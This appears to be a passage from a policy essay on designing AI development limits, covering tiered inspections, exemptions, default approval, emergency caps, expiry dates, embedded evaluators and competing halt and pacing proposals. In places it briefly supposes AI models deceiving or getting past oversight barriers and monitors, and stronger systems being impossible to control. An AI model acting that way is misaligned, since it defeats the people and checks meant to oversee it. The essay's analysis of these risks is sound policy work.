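The hash system could also create a privacy risk. An operator must keep the original records for as long as the treaty requires so that it can answer a challenge, and a chatbot's records include users' conversations. Hackers might steal the records, or the operator's own government might demand them, even though the foreign inspector would never read them.

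## Which designs keep a restriction reliable while lowering its cost?

Better inspection tools would make a strict limit less intrusive, but most of them are years away. Negotiators can reduce the burden sooner by changing the rules on whom inspectors examine closely, which uses are exempt, what happens when an office doesn't respond, and how a limit changes or ends. Each of these choices eases the burden somewhat but also gives a dangerous project a new way to evade the limit.

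### Tiers and exemptions

A rule with tiers applies the heaviest scrutiny only to the largest projects. Suppose, for illustration, that developers start 1,000 training runs a year, of which 50 are large, and that a full inspection takes 100 working days and a light check five. Inspecting every run fully would take 100,000 days. With two tiers the work falls to

50 × 100 + 950 × 5 = 9,750 days,

about a tenth as much, and the 950 smaller developers lose much less time.

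This works only if the measure used to sort runs tracks how dangerous they are. Otherwise, some dangerous runs will get the light check, and a developer who wants to avoid inspectors can aim just below the line, as reactor companies do with fuel enriched to slightly under 20%. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that sorts models by risk instead. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards existed. Risk is closer to what governments care about, but inspectors can't count it the way they can count operations before a run begins.

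Governments can also phase in a rule by the size of the site. Scher and colleagues consider making owners declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then start with the sites they can find, but countries would have longer to hide the rest.

A *carve-out* is an exemption for a defined safe use. MIRI's draft treaty mentions carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempt projects could train with more than 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and their smaller runs would be approved unless inspectors found a reason to refuse. The head of the treaty's technical body would decide which uses are safe, and either the United States or China could veto the decision. The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council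 to exempt a use, so other countries also had a say.

Exemptions preserve many of the benefits that a limit would otherwise block. But a developer could describe a general model as a medical one, since a model that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code is useful in medicine and almost everywhere else. Drafters can make this harder by defining an exemption by what the model can output rather than by its purpose. For example, a model that outputs only steering commands cannot run a swarm of agents. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks narrow systems could in principle provide many of the benefits of more dangerous ones, but he expects that relying on them would mean giving up more of those benefits than advocates of such "tool AI" hope. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

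Small risks from exemptions also add up. If regulators grant 200 exemptions, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. Regulators could set a limit on the total risk from all exemptions and divide it among them, as British officials did for the possible failures on Concorde.

### When an office does not answer

Under the earlier treaty, 30 days of silence from the agency counted as approval. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, though governments could appeal against excessive delays.

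Approval by default protects developers from a slow or obstructive office. But if the office can review 40 applications a month and receives 50, ten runs a month go ahead without review unless it extends the deadline. A developer with something to hide could add to the backlog by sending in dozens of harmless proposals.

MIRI's later draft requires approval from both the United States and China. Under that rule, the same office would read every application before it could be approved, but after a year it would have 120 applications waiting, or three months' work. Either government could also stall a competitor's project without giving a reason.

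A better rule would treat silence as approval where a mistake is easy to undo, and otherwise as refusal. MIRI's draft does something similar for hardware. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making machines need the agreement of both the United States and China, even when the buyer is a member, because a country could build a factory, leave the treaty and go on making chips for years.

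### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

If failing to stop a dangerous system is worse than restricting a safe one, a limit should be easier to lower than to raise. Under MIRI's proposal, emergency changes can lower the limit, shrink the permitted chip cluster or widen the research ban, but they lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve them. A developer could wait for a change to lapse, start training on day 31 and finish the same week, since 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed can perform 10^24 operations in about three days.

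Negotiators could make an emergency cut last until both countries agreed to lift it. That would close the gap, but cuts caused by false alarms would accumulate. Suppose there are two alarms a year, half of them false, and officials halve the cap after each one. After five years the cap would be 1,024 times lower than at the start, and 32 times lower than if officials had responded only to real alarms. Each cut would therefore need a review on a fixed date, and officials would need to publish their evidence for keeping it.

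Regulators should also loosen restrictions in response to evidence, as aviation regulators did when they allowed airlines to make longer flights over oceans. Carlsmith calls this "green-lighting". He thinks restraint should be less like a single long pause and more like a company's scaling policy, with checks at every new level of capability and a realistic way to pass them.

Within one country this is fairly easy to arrange. The developer gives its evidence to a regulator that builds no AI of its own, as the FAA certifies aircraft without making them. Rival countries, however, may have no reviewer they both trust. An American company would have to reveal its methods to people who might be working for China, and a leak could speed up secret projects that had evaded the limit. MIRI's later draft has this weakness, because both governments receive information about declared runs.

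Governments also have to decide how much evidence is enough. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1% that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than their sum, about 0.85 percentage points. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and research removes a fifth of what remains each year, the first year of delay lowers it by 2 points, but the fifth lowers it by only about 0.82, which is too little to justify waiting.

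| What the delay puts at risk | When waiting stops being worthwhile | Remaining risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today (0.75% a year) | After about 4 years | 3.8% |
| Humanity's survival (0.1% a year) | After about 13 years | 0.5% |

A government that insisted on formal proof of safety could still be waiting long after both dates. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who set such high standards without asking how fast the risk is falling. But his argument also supports a delay of several years if researchers make steady progress in the meantime.

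### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes governments justify a restriction again if they want to keep it. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Carlsmith suggests expiry dates for the international bodies that enforce restraint, so that they can't entrench themselves.

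A treaty that must be renewed could lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. If it needs renewal every three years and each renewal has a 90% chance of success, it has only a 39% chance of staying in force for 30 years. Developers can also prepare for its expiry. If methods improve threefold a year during a three-year pause, developers can increase their effective computing power 27-fold on the day the pause ends. Raising the limit in steps would spread this increase over several years and let people stop if something went wrong.

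A treaty's powers to question researchers and scan conversations threaten liberty most, so they could lapse unless governments renewed them. Its cap on training could stay in force until governments voted to lift it.

### Several barriers in place of one wide margin

Governments could also accept a narrower margin if they had other barriers, such as monitoring of finished models and the power to shut them down. In the bell-curve example with a limit 3.5 powers of ten below the central estimate, there is a 1 in 3,700 chance that danger begins below the limit. Raising the limit tenfold increases that chance to about 1 in 140. To return the risk of catastrophe to its original level, the other barriers would have to stop about 96% of dangerous models.

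The calculation fails if one cause can defeat every barrier, as happened with the backup generators at Fukushima. If one in 20 dangerous models could get past all the barriers with the same deception, the barriers would stop at most 95% of dangerous models, and the wider margin would be safer.

**Embedded evaluators** would be one such barrier. Amodei proposes that every leading AI company give an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly.

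Evaluators who can watch a training run may notice a problem long before a final test would reveal it, and they intrude on very few people outside the company. But they can't monitor a company that hasn't let them in. In the role Amodei describes, they would only verify and report, so someone else would need the power to stop a run.

### Four complete plans

These parts can form very different plans. The table compares MIRI's halt, Amodei's pacing plan of September 2026, the stepped limits OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, and the conditional treaty Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025.

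| | MIRI's halt | Amodei's pacing | OpenAI's stepped limits | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Training computation, chips and research | The rate of unchecked progress | How capable AI becomes relative to people | Models above a computing threshold, not yet chosen |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Companies and evaluators, then democratic governments, then all governments | Not settled | A network of government AI safety institutes |
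| How the margin is kept | A cap below existing models, and research bans to stop it eroding | Extra time for safety work, which evaluators confirm | Adequate safeguards before each limit | Audits of models, security and management |
| What people give up | Larger general models, some scientific freedom and America's lead | Some speed, and some company secrecy | Progress beyond a limit until safeguards are ready | Time and secrecy, and progress during any pause |
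| How it ends | No date, only broad conditions | No date; companies go on developing at a slower pace | Each limit gives way to the next | A pause ends when the risk becomes acceptable |

**Conditions for ending the halt.** Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their halt, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. But they leave the details open, and the United States and China would have to agree that the conditions had been met. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that any pause would have a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban. It cites restrictions involving human genomes as an example of bans that governments may never lift.

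MIRI argues that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can always end early. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. The extra years are a safety margin, and like any safety margin, they impose a burden whether or not they turn out to be necessary.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about who would do the safety research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, and wants to use the time mainly to have AI systems do the work. If he is right, a few years could be enough, but a halt that froze AI at a weak level could waste them. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be impossible to trust or control. If they are right,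 a short pause would end with the main problem unsolved.

OpenAI's plan still has neither a numerical limit nor an enforcer. The company had earlier called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, and such a body might become the enforcer. Until somebody fills these gaps, companies would be judging their own safeguards, and several have already loosened their rules under competition. Amodei's plan is further along because its first step needs no agreement between rivals. But it has no number for the pace either, and he says some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

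**Waiting for warning signs.** The conditional treaty costs least if AI turns out to be safe, because development continues until auditors find a problem. But they may find it late or not at all. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests. They quote the British government's AI safety institute, which says its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

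A researcher named Righetti raises another problem. A model that can answer questions about biology isn't necessarily dangerous, so a worrying result on a test of that knowledge may not persuade governments to act. He suggests tests with an unmistakable meaning, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI helps novices to make a biological weapon. Evidence that it did would be persuasive, but the model would already be at the danger level for that weapon.

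MIRI therefore wants governments to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model. The Hugging Face incident shows that some warnings do come before a catastrophe, but there may be little time to respond. Amodei thought a much more destructive swarm might be possible within 6 to 12 months. A conditional treaty would need a pause that takes effect automatically when auditors report an agreed warning sign, because negotiating a pause after the warning could easily take longer than that.

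### When restraint helps and when it backfires

All four plans eventually depend on rivals holding back together. People often treat an AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence before its rival runs a 50% risk of extinction. The risk is 60% if the rival builds it first and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values its own victory at one, extinction at zero, and a world order shared with its rival at *m*. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9*m*, so restraint is better whenever *m* is above 0.56. If the rival races, the country should race too, because winning gives it both a lower risk and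 an outcome it prefers. A treaty that each side can verify might therefore be enough to keep both from racing, even without heavy punishments. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a treaty would fail with a government that thinks the risk of extinction is imaginary.

Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research. He doubts that a halt could last for decades, mainly because governments can't easily monitor improvements in methods.

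He worries most that international restraint could concentrate power. If countries merged their AI projects to enforce a limit, or one country used military superiority to impose it, whoever ran the system could become extremely powerful. Restraint could also let authoritarian countries overtake democracies that had slowed down, or leave the world exposed for longer to pandemics and wars that better AI might prevent. A badly designed limit could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. These dangers make him more optimistic about domestic regulation than about a world treaty, but he still supports serious work on both.

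### Building defences instead

Opponents of worldwide limits can argue that societies deal with most dangerous technologies by adapting to them, for example by vaccinating people, repairing insecure software and training emergency services. Defences don't require an agreement with China or inspectors in data centres, and they still help if some country builds dangerous AI in secret. People also keep the benefits of more capable models, such as finding security flaws before attackers do.

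Scher and colleagues reply that attackers sometimes have a lasting advantage, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might be able to attack vital computer systems before defenders finish securing them. Superintelligence could also produce kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for. They think at least one technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Suppose AI makes ten new kinds of attack possible, and defenders have a 90% chance of being ready for each. If those chances are independent, defenders have only a 35% chance of being ready for all ten.

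That is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but defence can still complement limits. If networks are secured well enough that only a much more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe, the danger level for that kind of attack rises, and the same limit leaves a wider margin. Governments could support this by exempting defensive research from the limit, under the same supervision as medical research.

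### What is in force, and what is still a draft

By early December 2026, no country had adopted any of the four plans as law. The closest rule to a tier in force is the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU's required safety margin applies only to companies that signed its voluntary code. Anthropic has committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. MIRI's halt, OpenAI's stepped limits and the conditional treaty remain proposals.

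The US Congress has many AI bills but has passed none of the major ones. In September, senators were promoting an AI "kill switch" bill, a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill, but none had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Three later proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

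| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |

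Anthropic circulated a weaker bill of its own. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That standard leaves almost no safety margin, because a danger is already very close by the time a court can recognise it as imminent. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

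The SAFE AI Act draft, which has one Republican supporter, is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let a federal agency require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. The agency could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The agency could enforce limits at least within the United States, whereas OpenAI's plan has no enforcer, but the numerical limits would still have to be set later.

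A limit on the rate of growth provides a safety margin in the form of time. At the pace Ivanov found for open models, developers would reach a danger level 20 points above today's best model in a year and a half. A limit of five points a year would extend that to four years. But they would still reach it, so the extra time helps only if researchers use it to make the models safer or governments then decide to stop further growth.

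The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, the safety margin in any computation limit that Congress based on today's models would shrink by a factor of 5 to 15 before the limit took effect.
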